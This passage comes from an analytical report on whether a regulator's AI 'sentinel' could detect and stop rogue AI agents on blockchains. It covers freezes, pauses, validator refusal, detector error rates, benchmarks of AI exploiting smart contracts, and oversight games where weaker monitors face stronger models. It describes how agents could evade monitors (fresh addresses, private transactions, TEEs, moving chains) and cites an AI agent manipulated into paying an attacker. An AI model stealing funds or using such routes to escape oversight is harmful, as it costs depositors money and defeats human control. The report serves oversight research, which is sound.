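A contract with a pause function checks a stored setting before each deposit or withdrawal, and refuses if the setting is on. The code specifies which addresses may change the setting. The contract's owners would give a sentinel this power by adding its address to that list, and the sentinel could then pause the contract in the next block.

Balancer's developers had given each pool a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that users could eventually be sure nobody would lock up their money. In the older pools, the period had ended and the theft succeeded. In the newer pools, the team paused trading after a security company's software detected the attack.

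People who can pause a contract are often too slow to save it from an attack. In October 2024, thieves compromised the wallets of developers at Radiant Capital, a lending service. Its council took almost two hours to pause the service on every network, and the thieves stole $50 million. Cork Protocol paused its markets within about an hour of an attack in May 2025, which protected the other markets, but the thief had already emptied one.

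A pause is easy to lift, but it locks out every depositor until then. Some contracts limit this harm by allowing narrower pauses. Aave, a large lending service, can pause the market in a single asset and leave the rest open. A pause also protects only the contract that has the function. It does not freeze money already in the agent's wallet, and an agent that writes its own contract has no reason to include a pause function for a regulator.

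### Freezing tokens through their issuer

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually dollars. The two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, are smart contracts that check a blacklist before each transfer. If the issuer blacklists an agent's address, the agent keeps its private key but cannot move the tokens. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the key. Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is true for ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer, but not for the most widely used dollar tokens.

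Issuers often use their power to freeze tokens. Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster* reports that, by Tether's own count, the company had frozen more than $7 billion over illicit activity as of November 2026, working with over 360 law-enforcement agencies in 73 countries. Elem and Talmon describe Tether's January 2026 freeze of $182 million, in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, as its largest until then.

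A freeze takes effect quickly once the issuer has decided on it. On 9 November 2026, Tether blocked five Ethereum addresses holding about $24.35 million, and all five entries appeared in the same block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). Reaching the decision takes longer. A joint unit of Tether, the Tron network and TRM Labs froze funds within 24 hours of police requests. It shut down in August 2026 amid slow responses and poor coordination, according to people Bloomberg interviewed. Its successor accepts requests directly from the police but has not announced a target time.

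The issuer can also decline. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* describes a fraud victim who sent Tether the address of a wallet involved in the theft of his retirement savings. Tether replied that it was "not in a position to determine the validity of these transfers". The wallet was sending money to an address of Huione, a group that the US Treasury had already called a critical node for money laundering. To avoid the same response, a sentinel would need a standing agreement with the issuer or a legal order.

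Some issuers can also take the tokens back. After the Balancer theft, a group of seven keyholders at StakeWise, which issues tokens representing staked cryptocurrency, destroyed the thief's StakeWise tokens and created replacements at an address that StakeWise's community controlled. This recovered $20.7 million without affecting other holders. StakeWise then began a vote on giving up this power.

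An issuer can undo a freeze by removing the address from its blacklist. Freezes endanger lawful users mainly when several people's funds share an address. If an agent deposits stolen USDT in a trading pool, freezing the pool's address would also lock up everyone else's USDT there.

### Refusing an agent's transactions

Validators could leave an agent's transactions out of their blocks. On Ethereum this mostly causes delay, because a different validator proposes each block and any one of them can include the transaction. If a share $q$ of proposers refuse and the rest accept, the average wait is

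$$\frac{1}{1-q}\ \text{blocks}.$$

In November 2022, after the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, about 79% of Ethereum's blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with sanctioned addresses. At that rate, such a transaction would wait just under five blocks on average, or about a minute. If 99% of blocks left it out, the average wait would be 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. To keep a transaction out for good, a majority of validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contained it.

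On Sui, a newer network, refusal is much more powerful. Validators with at least two-thirds of the stake (the money they have put up as security) must approve a transaction, so a little over one-third can block it. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Validators refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which trapped $162 million. The thief had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators can't block transactions.

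The validators' refusal froze the money but could not return it, because only the thief had the keys. Cetus asked for a vote on changing the network's software so that the money could move without the thief's signature. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, abstained, and 90.9% of the stake voted in favour. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. The validators disabled two addresses and inconvenienced almost nobody else, but they also showed that a large enough majority on Sui can override anyone's ownership.

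Freezing specific addresses can fail to stop a thief from moving stolen tokens. After the Balancer theft, the company behind another network, Sonic, introduced a function in less than two hours that blocked transfers from the suspected thief's addresses. But many tokens let their holder authorise someone else to move them by signing a message. The thief used such signatures to move the tokens through an address that Sonic had not frozen, and 78.5% of the money escaped.

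Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found active freezing functions in 16 and judged that another 19 could add them with minor changes. VeChain, one of the listed networks, objected that its validators enforce a blocklist its community voted for in 2019, and that no administrator controls it. Even on Bybit's count, the other 131 networks had neither a freezing function nor an easy way to add one, and an agent could choose among them.

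Many cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum have a sequencer, a service, usually run by one company, that decides the order of transactions. In January 2026, one of these networks, Linea, began simulating each transaction first and dropping any that would break safety rules the contracts' developers had registered. A sentinel working with a sequencer could also refuse an agent's transactions before they ran. On some of these networks, though, users can bypass the sequencer by submitting a transaction through Ethereum itself, which delays the transaction.

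### Taking the money first

If a flaw lets anyone empty a contract, a sentinel could empty it before the agent does and return the money to its owners. It would need no special power to do this. The sentinel would watch for an attack among the pending transactions, copy it, replace the attacker's address with its own, and offer a higher fee so that its own transaction goes first.

Friendly hackers, working by hand and with bots, have taken funds before an attacker could. On 30 July 2023, thieves exploited a flaw in several pools of the exchange Curve, causing losses of about $62 million. The owner of a trading bot, who goes by c0ffeebabe.eth, got ahead of one attacker, took 2,879 ether worth about $5.4 million, and returned it to Curve. The returned ether was worth under a tenth of the total losses. This method fails when the attacker sends the transaction privately, and a capable agent would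 know to do so.

Depositors depend on the rescuer to return their money. A bot's owner could keep it, and a sentinel that mistook an ordinary trade for an attack would take a lawful user's money. Some services now agree in advance, through a standard contract called the Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement, to protect rescuers who act in good faith.

Participants can also set traps. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) describes how two brothers used decoy transactions to attract trading bots on Ethereum. They exploited a software flaw to see the bots' private transactions, then substituted others that cost the bots' owners about $25 million. In November 2026, a judge acquitted the brothers of wire fraud. A sentinel could try similar tricks on an agent that trades by predictable rules, though the acquittal doesn't settle whether a public authority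 may legally do so.

### Halting or rewriting a chain

Validators can stop a network by ceasing to produce blocks. BNB Chain's validators did this in October 2022, during a theft of about $570 million from a bridge. This slowed the loss, but it also stopped everyone else's payments. In December 2025, validators of the Flow network halted it after someone created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. They then restored service while restricting 1,060 addresses, under 0.01% of the total, and had the counterfeits destroyed. Ethereum's validators are too numerous and independent for anyone to arrange such a halt quickly.

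Rewriting is slower still. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in it to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The contract held the money in a separate account for several weeks before anyone could withdraw it, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. A group of them used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

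The developers first proposed that miners, who then did the work of validators, refuse any transaction that released the stolen money. But a miner had to run a transaction to find out whether it did, and the sender paid no fee if the miner refused it. The developers dropped the plan after researchers found that an attacker could overwhelm the network with transactions that took a lot of computation, without paying for them.

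On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This is called a hard fork because computers that keep the old software end up on a separate ledger. The minority that kept it continued their ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins. A sentinel could ask for a hard fork but could not order one. In December 2025, Gnosis Chain used a hard fork to recover $9.4 million from the Balancer theft. That took about 30 days, and an earlier freeze had to hold the money in the meantime.

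Elem and Talmon compare 52 well-documented interventions by who made the decision. Small groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. The slower methods had higher success scores (38% for keyholders, 54% for councils and 88% for votes), but the score for votes is based on only five cases. In at least two of those, Cetus and Gnosis, a freeze had secured the money before the vote, so the scores don't justify putting an urgent decision to a vote. Interventions against particular accounts or functions did about as well as those against whole services or networks, with average scores of 43.5% and 40.4%. A sentinel would therefore probably lose little by using narrow powers where they exist.

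### Cutting off hosts, models and exchanges

A sentinel could also ask the companies that an agent depends on to stop serving it. The host and the model provider can each cut it off within seconds if they have prepared. Both can restore service later, except where shutting down a TEE destroys the only copy of a key. An agent can switch to another supplier or, as Hu and Rong note, to someone's own hardware, so the sentinel would do better to have every known supplier cut it off at the same time, without warning the agent.

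Exchanges and custodial wallets offer more control over money because a company holds the private keys and can refuse to sign the agent's transactions. Marino and Juels note that an agent could get around these controls with mixers, which hide where money came from.

Hu and Fangting compare this kind of control to quarantine. Websites stop listing the agent, issuers freeze its stablecoins, and oracles, which supply contracts with outside data such as prices, refuse to serve it. The agent's contracts remain on the blockchain. The people most at risk are customers who share something with the agent, such as a server, a model account or an address in which an exchange pools its users' money.

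### Tornado Cash

The US government's campaign against Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, was the closest thing so far to a test of state power against a program that nobody can switch off. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool. They later withdraw it to a new address with a cryptographic proof that shows they made one of the deposits, but not which one. The developers gave up control of the main pools in 2020, so nobody could pause or change them.

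On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and listed its contract addresses, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. Companies reacted at once. The project's website and code repository went offline, and Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Someone then sent small, unsolicited sums from Tornado Cash to well-known people, and some websites blocked the recipients' wallets.

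The contracts kept running, but fewer people used them. The analytics company Chainalysis found that the money flowing in fell by 68% in the first 30 days. The effect weakened with time, and deposits in the first half of 2024 came to about $1.9 billion, more than in the whole of 2023. These dollar totals also depend on the price of ether and the timing of large thefts, so they are only a rough measure of the sanctions' effect. Still, they suggest that the sanctions deterred many users for a while without stopping determined ones, including thieves.

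A federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2023, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in November 2024. The appeals court reasoned that the law let the Treasury block property, but that a contract nobody can own, control or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in May 2024. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the jurors could not agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money and to violate the sanctions. Prosecutors alleged that he had knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion.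 In 2026 they asked for an October retrial on the two undecided charges, while Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes his objection that he faced up to 40 years for "a protocol I don't control".

No court verdict on Storm can change the contracts, and a sentinel with the Treasury's full authority could not have changed them either. It could have blocked the website and asked Circle for the freeze within seconds, but the pools would have kept accepting ether.

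The table compares the interventions on the same points. The times cover carrying out a decision and exclude the time needed to persuade whoever holds the power to act.

| Intervention | Who holds the power | How fast it works | Can it be undone? | Lawful users also hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a contract | Addresses that its code names | Next block | Yes, but missed trades and repayments may cause lasting loss | Everyone using the contract or the paused function |
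| Freeze a token | Its issuer | Next block | Yes; harder if the issuer has destroyed the tokens | Anyone sharing the frozen address |
| Refuse transactions | Validators or a sequencer | Immediate, but often only a delay | Yes | Few, if the list of addresses is accurate |
| Take endangered money first | Anyone able to exploit the flaw | Same block as the attack, or earlier | Only if the rescuer returns the money | Depositors, until they get it back |
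| Halt a chain | Enough of its validators acting together | Minutes to hours | Yes, but not the effects of the delay | Everyone on the network |
| Rewrite a chain | Most of its validators and users | Weeks | Only by another rewrite; the old chain may survive | Potentially everyone, through a split or a loss of trust |
| Cut off hosting or a model | The host or model provider | Seconds to minutes | Usually, unless a sealed key is lost | Customers who share the server or account |
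| Close an exchange account or custodial wallet | The company holding the money or keys | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Customers whose money the company pools with the agent's |

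## Could it tell a rogue agent from a lawful one?

A sentinel could probably recognise many thefts from the ledger, particularly those that copy earlier ones. It would be harder to tell whether an AI controlled an address, and the ledger would rarely show whether an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Rogue acts are also so rare among ordinary transactions that even a sentinel with a low error rate could raise a hundred false alarms for every true one.

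To call an agent rogue, a sentinel has to determine whether an AI is running the address, whether the act is harmful, and whether the agent had permission. One answer doesn't settle the others, because a person can steal without any AI, and an agent can lose its owner's savings on a trade the owner allowed.

### What the ledger shows

Anyone can see which address signed a transaction, when it entered a block, how much it moved and which contracts it called. An observer can also rerun the transaction to list every call between contracts. Many theft detectors use this list, called an execution trace.

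The ledger doesn't record who holds the key, why they signed or whose instructions they were following. An agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) leaves even less to inspect because, as Allen and colleagues note, a TEE can also conceal the user's intent and the program's input. A TEE can prove which code is running, but that proof would not reveal every hijacking, because the hijacker may have changed what the agent read without touching its code.

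### Is an AI running the address?

Researchers can pick out automated addresses fairly well, but most automation on blockchains is ordinary software. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening* (Korolev, 2026) describes a commercial system that scores addresses by their position in the network of who has paid whom. One of its detectors is designed to find autonomous agents. When it flagged one Ethereum address in 100, it found 98% of the known examples. At one in 1,000 it found 79%, and at one in 10,000 only 29%. Ethereum had 323 million addresses in the data, so even the middle setting flags about 323,000. The largest groups among the known examples were programs that don't need a language model, such as exchange routers, which direct trades, and trading bots.

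Bots that imitate people are harder to find. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics*, sorted 15,813 Ethereum wallets into human users, arbitrage bots and "Sybil" bots, which pose as many separate people to collect rewards. They first removed transactions with contracts that would have revealed a wallet's type, such as a marketplace used mainly by humans. The best model classified 87% of wallets correctly. Another model was better at finding Sybil bots, but it caught only 59% of them and misclassified 18% of the human users. The data end in May 2022, more than two years before Spore.fun launched.

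A sentinel might also have trouble deciding which addresses belong to the same program. Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Solana Bots* that a bot rarely corresponds to a single entity on the blockchain. They studied 200 addresses that sent 44 million transactions in a month and found four patterns of behaviour, which differed mainly in the number of transactions and how often they succeeded. But the researchers took the addresses from public rankings of bot services, so they already knew that these were bots.

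Better clues exist off the blockchain. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour on a web page can reveal which of 14 AI models is running it, with scores of up to 96%. But the classifier failed when the software around the model changed, and a blockchain transaction contains no clicks or scrolling to analyse.

A law could avoid the question by letting the sentinel stop any harmful transaction, regardless of who sent it. The sentinel would then have power over people's money as well as agents', which goes well beyond the original proposal.

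### Is the act harmful?

Suppose a token sells for $1.00 on one exchange and $1.05 on another. An arbitrage bot takes out a flash loan, which it must repay within the same transaction. It buys the token on the cheaper exchange, sells it on the other, repays the loan and keeps the difference. This is lawful and helps bring the two prices together.

A thief can also use a flash loan to make a large trade that pushes up a token's price. The thief then borrows from a lending program against the overpriced tokens, repays the flash loan and keeps the rest. A friendly hacker who gets in first may make the same calls in the same order, but send the money to a different address.

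All three borrow heavily, trade through several contracts and finish with a profit. A sentinel that understood the lending program's rules could distinguish the arbitrage from the theft, because the theft leaves depositors short and the arbitrage does not. The rescue also leaves them short until the rescuer returns the money. When c0ffeebabe.eth carried out a rescue during the Curve attack, nothing in the transaction could show that the bot's owner would give the money back.

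In *GenDetect*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested one of the more general detectors. The detector uses contracts' source code to translate the calls in an execution trace into financial actions, such as swapping or borrowing. It then discards irrelevant calls, compares the remaining actions with those of known attacks, and flags close matches. It ignores the order of the actions, so rearranging the steps of an old attack does little to hide it.

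When Cai and colleagues trained and tested the detector on different parts of one collection, it caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transactions. In two tests on collections it had not been trained on, it caught 77% and 73% of attacks. Forta, a competing tool, caught 66% and 65%. The slowest analyses took about 0.7 seconds, which is fast enough for Ethereum but longer than the time between Solana blocks.

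Those results are good, but the detector relies on attackers repeating themselves. Cai and colleagues found that more than 69% of attacks closely resembled an earlier one, and they designed the system to learn from the first attack of a given kind and stop the copies. If an agent discovered a new kind of flaw, the system would have no example to learn from until the agent had carried out the first theft.

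Korolev's system looks for criminal addresses rather than criminal transactions. When set to flag one address in 1,000, it caught at least one address in each of 40 cases, out of 68 known cases that included hacks and sanctions listings. Random flagging would have caught about 0.26 cases. However, the system scored each address on its complete history, including any activity after the crime, so the test doesn't show that it could have given a warning in time.

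Errors may also repeatedly affect the same kinds of user. *DeFiFusion* (2026) describes a price-manipulation detector that missed three attacks resembling ordinary high-value activity. All its false alarms came from a cluster of nine nearly identical transactions among 1,150 harmless ones. A lawful trader with an unusual strategy could face a freeze each time they used it.

Researchers also have few confirmed attacks to learn from. For this reason, *Defending the Peg* (2026), which covers attacks on stablecoins, introduces a simulated dataset. Its detector gave false alarms, mainly because some lawful rapid trading resembles an attack. The researchers accept these errors in order to miss fewer attacks. That is reasonable when a person checks the alarm, but much less so when the alarm freezes someone's money.

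### Did the agent have permission?

A valid signature proves only that a person or program used the private key. When an attacker tricked AIxbt into paying out $100,000, the agent signed the payment with its own wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) makes the general point that a blockchain alone cannot show whether someone manipulated an agent or whether the agent stayed within its mandate.

The Bybit theft had the same feature, because the authorised signers approved the malicious transaction themselves. Cai and colleagues' detector missed it, as did the four other tools they tested, two of which failed with errors. They also report that thefts using leaked private keys leave nothing abnormal in the execution trace.

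Experts can try to infer a sender's purpose, but it takes effort. For *Know Your Intent* (2025), ten people, including anti-money-laundering staff from exchanges, labeled 600 transactions, with two of them examining each one separately. Their labels were still informed guesses about the senders' intentions.

A sentinel wouldn't always need to know what an agent's principal had allowed. If an agent robs a lending program, its principal's permission is no defence. Permission matters most when an agent spends its principal's own money. In that case, the principal could give the regulator a list of limits to check payments against. That depends on cooperation and reliable records, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found valid registration files for only 29.3% of the agents on Ethereum's main identity registry.

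### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network handles 5 million transactions a day and 50 of them come from rogue agents. The sentinel catches 95% of the rogue transactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 47 or 48 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 50}{0.95 \times 50 + 0.001 \times 4{,}999{,}950} \approx 0.94\%$$

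Fewer than 1% of the sentinel's alarms are right, even though it classifies 99.9% of transactions correctly. Reducing the false-positive rate, the share of lawful transactions it flags, matters far more here than catching the last few rogue agents.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 9% |
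| 1 in 105,000 | 47 or 48 | 50% |
| 1 in 10.4 million | About one every two days | 99% |

Published error rates need careful reading here. Cai and colleagues ran their detector on about 3 million Ethereum exchange transactions and reported a false-positive rate of 3%, measured as a share of all the transactions it flagged. The detector flagged 738 attacks, 56 of them previously undisclosed, and 79 harmless transactions. It also flagged 1,862 transactions by arbitrage bots and similar traders, which the researchers did not count as false positives.

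The 79 errors are only about 1 in 38,000 of the 3 million transactions. If the bots' trades also count as errors, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,500, and attacks make up only 28% of the flags. Counting them all as errors may be too harsh, since some of these trades profit at other users' expense. Cai and colleagues excluded the bots using their past behaviour and existing labels. A sentinel could do the same for established bots, but a new lawful bot would have no history or label to check.

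Korolev similarly warns that setting a detector to flag one address in 1,000 determines the number of alarms but not how many are false, because nobody knows how many criminals are in the population.

A larger share of the sentinel's alarms would be right if it first set aside transactions that are too simple to be an exploit. Cai and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of traffic involves no more than two contract calls. In the example, that would leave 15,000 transactions a day and about 15 false alarms, so roughly three alarms in four would be right. I think this is too optimistic, because the remaining transactions are the ones most easily confused with attacks, which would probably raise the error rate. The filter would also miss some rogue acts, because a hijacked agent can pay its attacker with a simple transfer.

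Without the filter, spending five minutes on each alarm in the example would take about 53 people, which a regulator could manage. Acting on every alarm automatically would interrupt about 5,000 lawful transactions a day, and many people would seek redress. The regulator could require stronger evidence to intervene than to raise an alarm, but the sentinel would then miss more rogue agents.

### A test of the Sentinel Agents prototype

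The latest version of *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, dated 9 November 2026, reports a test on messages between agents, not blockchain transactions. The researchers used 1,000 messages written by an AI model, half of them attacks. They deliberately made many of the harmless messages look suspicious, for example by including a quoted attack.

A small language model, Gemma 4 12B, caught 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. It caught all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. Fixed rules that search for telltale phrases caught 130 attacks, all of them easy. Adding the rules to the language model caught no further attacks and produced 27 more false alarms.

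88% of Gemma 4's alarms were right because half the messages were attacks. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 messages, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. In a separate test on longer conversations, a check for suspicious behaviour flagged all 25 conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

The language model took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, which is most of the interval between two Ethereum blocks. A regulator could afford faster computers and larger models, and the larger models might make fewer mistakes. It would still need access to the messages, which an agent sealed in a TEE could hide.

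### Avoiding recognition

An agent trying to avoid recognition could use addresses with no history, spread its activity among them, make its transactions resemble lawful ones, or send its transactions privately.

Korolev tested the detectors against eight kinds of simulated adversary, including money launderers. In one test, the adversaries started from addresses that the system already rated as highly suspicious, and it appeared to detect all eight. When they started from randomly chosen addresses, their scores barely differed from the background and the system detected none. A regulator that saw only the first test would have badly overestimated the system, although simulated adversaries may not behave like real criminals.

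The system also failed to link addresses across blockchains. Korolev examined 168 candidate pairs, and none paired addresses on different chains. If a rogue agent moved its money to a new chain, the system would treat it as a new agent.

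## Could it keep pace with the agents it polices, and would that start an arms race?

A sentinel could probably keep pace with rogue agents at finding flaws in smart contracts, because a regulator can use the same AI models and the searches are cheap to run. It would often struggle to act on what it found, since many contracts can't be repaired. A sentinel might start an arms race, because thieves after large sums and rival governments would have a reason to spend more, though thieves after small sums might give up.

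### What a sentinel has to match

The skill a sentinel needs depends on its task. A sentinel that asks an issuer to freeze stolen tokens only has to recognise the theft quickly. One that gets a contract paused before an attack has to find the flaw before the rogue agent does. One that moves money at risk to safety before any attack begins has to write a working exploit.

The sentinel also has the harder task, because an agent needs only one flaw that the sentinel has missed. Suppose 200 contracts have flaws, and the sentinel and a rogue agent each independently find 60% of them. The sentinel would miss 48 of the 120 that the agent finds. If both used the same model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, so the sentinel would miss fewer of the agent's finds. But the regulator wouldn't know which model each agent used, so it might have to run several models.

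### Tests on smart contracts

Researchers measure these skills on copies of blockchains, where a successful theft takes nobody's money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to write a program that leaves it with more cryptocurrency than it started with. Given eight attempts at each contract, ten models together succeeded on 207.

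Because some models may have read about these thefts during training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such contracts and took $3.7 million in simulated money. The best models' simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. However, two contracts accounted for 92% of the total, so the success rate, which rose from 2% to 56% in a year, is a better guide to progress.

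A sentinel also needs to find flaws, and someone has to repair them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that scores detection, repair and exploitation separately on 117 serious flaws, mostly from public auditing competitions. A repair counts only if the contract still works and the attack fails. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports lower launch scores for the other two skills, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 45.6% on detection and GPT-5.3-Codex at 41.5% on repair.

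OpenAI reports that agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one. Stopping early does not hinder a thief, but a sentinel that did so would leave the contract's other flaws open. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a later study, quotes the original paper's conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". If that is right, difficulty finding flaws holds back rogue agents too.

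There are reasons to treat the EVMbench scores with some caution. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that the benchmark uses fewer flaws to test repair and exploitation than to test detection. The auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

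*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 541 real thefts from nine blockchains. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair. The exploitation score overstates what an agent could do alone, because the researchers told the model which function was faulty and what kind of fault it had, whereas in the detection test the model had to work out both.

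| Test | Detection | Exploitation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, thefts after training | Not tested | 65% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Not tested |
| EVMbench | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 71.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| CyberChainBench | 37.5% (GPT-5.5) | 43.7% (GPT-5.5) | 23.4% (GPT-5.5) |

Blocking an attack was much easier than repairing the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its patches also let all the lawful transactions in the test go through. A sentinel judged only on the thefts it prevented could therefore score well while blocking lawful transactions.

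Developers could not repair most of the contracts in the collection, because 388 of the 541 had no built-in way to replace the code. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94.

An agent doesn't need the best model to be dangerous. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 a case, compared with $2.39 a case for GPT-5.5. It scored only 7.4% on repair. A regulator using GPT-5.5 would have a modest lead at exploitation over a thief using DeepSeek's model, and a much larger one at repair. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and those would probably do better on all three skills.

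### The cost of looking first

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimated who could afford to search for flaws in smart contracts. Their system, A1, gives a language model a contract's address and tools for reading its code and balances. The model writes an exploit, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and uses the result to improve the next one, making up to five attempts. Together, six models reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts. The average cost of a run ranged from about one cent to $3.59, depending on the model.

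Gervais and Zhou then imagined an attacker and a defender scanning every new contract with the same system. Each scan costs $c$, and a share $\rho$ of contracts have an exploitable flaw worth $V$. Each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. An attacker who wins takes the full amount, but a defender receives only a bounty, a reward equal to a share $b$ of it. The sums at which they break even are

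$$V_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{2c}{\rho}, \qquad V_{\text{defender}} = \frac{2c}{b\rho}.$$

If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is flawed and the bounty is 10%, the attacker breaks even on flaws worth $6,000 and the defender on flaws worth $60,000. Either side spends $3,000 on scans for each flaw it finds and wins half the time, so each win has to bring in $6,000. The defender needs a flaw worth ten times that because the bounty is a tenth of the flaw's value.

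The difference comes entirely from the bounty, and a publicly funded sentinel wouldn't depend on one. If the regulator counts the full loss it prevents as its benefit, $b = 1$ and it also breaks even at $6,000. Gervais and Zhou say restoring the balance would require either bounties close to the full value at risk or a tenfold fall in defenders' costs. Public funding would have much the same effect as a full-value bounty.

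The regulator would still have some disadvantages. The $3 cost of a scan doesn't include hardware or the staff who check results. If those raised it to $30, the regulator would again need $60,000 to break even. It would also face more than one attacker. If nine attackers and a sentinel were all equally likely to find a flaw first, the sentinel would lose nine races out of ten, and the regulator would need $30,000 to break even at $3 a scan.

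Attackers can also fund further attacks with the money they steal, and $100,000 buys about 33,000 more scans. When a sentinel prevents a theft of that size, the money stays with the depositors, and the regulator still has to ask the government for next year's budget.

That budget needn't be large. Developers deployed 9.4 million contracts on BNB Chain in six months of 2025. Xiao and colleagues narrowed these to 2,849 that had public code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available to trade. Scanning them all with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and revealed two previously unknown flaws worth a combined $3,694. At the same price, scanning all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million.

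Finding the two flaws was not enough to protect the money. The researchers warned one developer, who didn't reply, and had no way to contact the other. An anonymous friendly hacker rescued the money from the first contract. Four days after the researchers found the second flaw, a thief independently exploited it and took about $1,000. A sentinel without special powers over that contract could have protected the money only by taking it first.

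Scanning early could leave time for human review. In 19 past thefts that Gervais and Zhou studied, about half the flaws had existed for more than 24 days before thieves used them. In their simulation, the best model produced an exploit in time in 46.5% of cases if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27.0% if it started a day later and 21.0% a week later. An official could use the early warning to contact the developers or request a pause. But these delays come from past thefts, and Gervais and Zhou warn that the data would no longer apply if attackers had A1 too.

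### Supervising a stronger model

A regulator might also end up using a weaker model than the agents it polices. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this problem through games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They rated models with Elo scores, a system from chess that predicts the chance of winning from the difference in ratings:

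$$p_{\text{Guard}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers also gave each model a rating for general ability, because greater general ability doesn't improve play equally in every game. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises with general ability and eventually levels off.

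They used the results to project how a Guard would do against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher. Where a chain of overseers helped, the Guard could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would oversee a stronger one, and so on up to the Houdini.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
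| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than a coin toss. Backdoor Code is the game closest to a sentinel's work, and in it greater general ability helped the attackers more than the Guards. However, stronger attackers succeeded more because they more often managed to write a working backdoor, not because they hid it better. The 10% figure is also an extrapolation. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers didn't clearly win more than half the time against the weakest Guards.

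The comparison is too pessimistic for an obvious theft, since a sentinel can detect that depositors' money has gone without understanding the agent's plan. It may be too optimistic for subtler behaviour, because the Guard could read the whole program, and a sentinel couldn't if the agent ran in a TEE. In either case, a regulator that took a year to approve each new model could fall well behind, since the top exploitation score on EVMbench more than doubled in about six months.

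### When competition becomes an arms race

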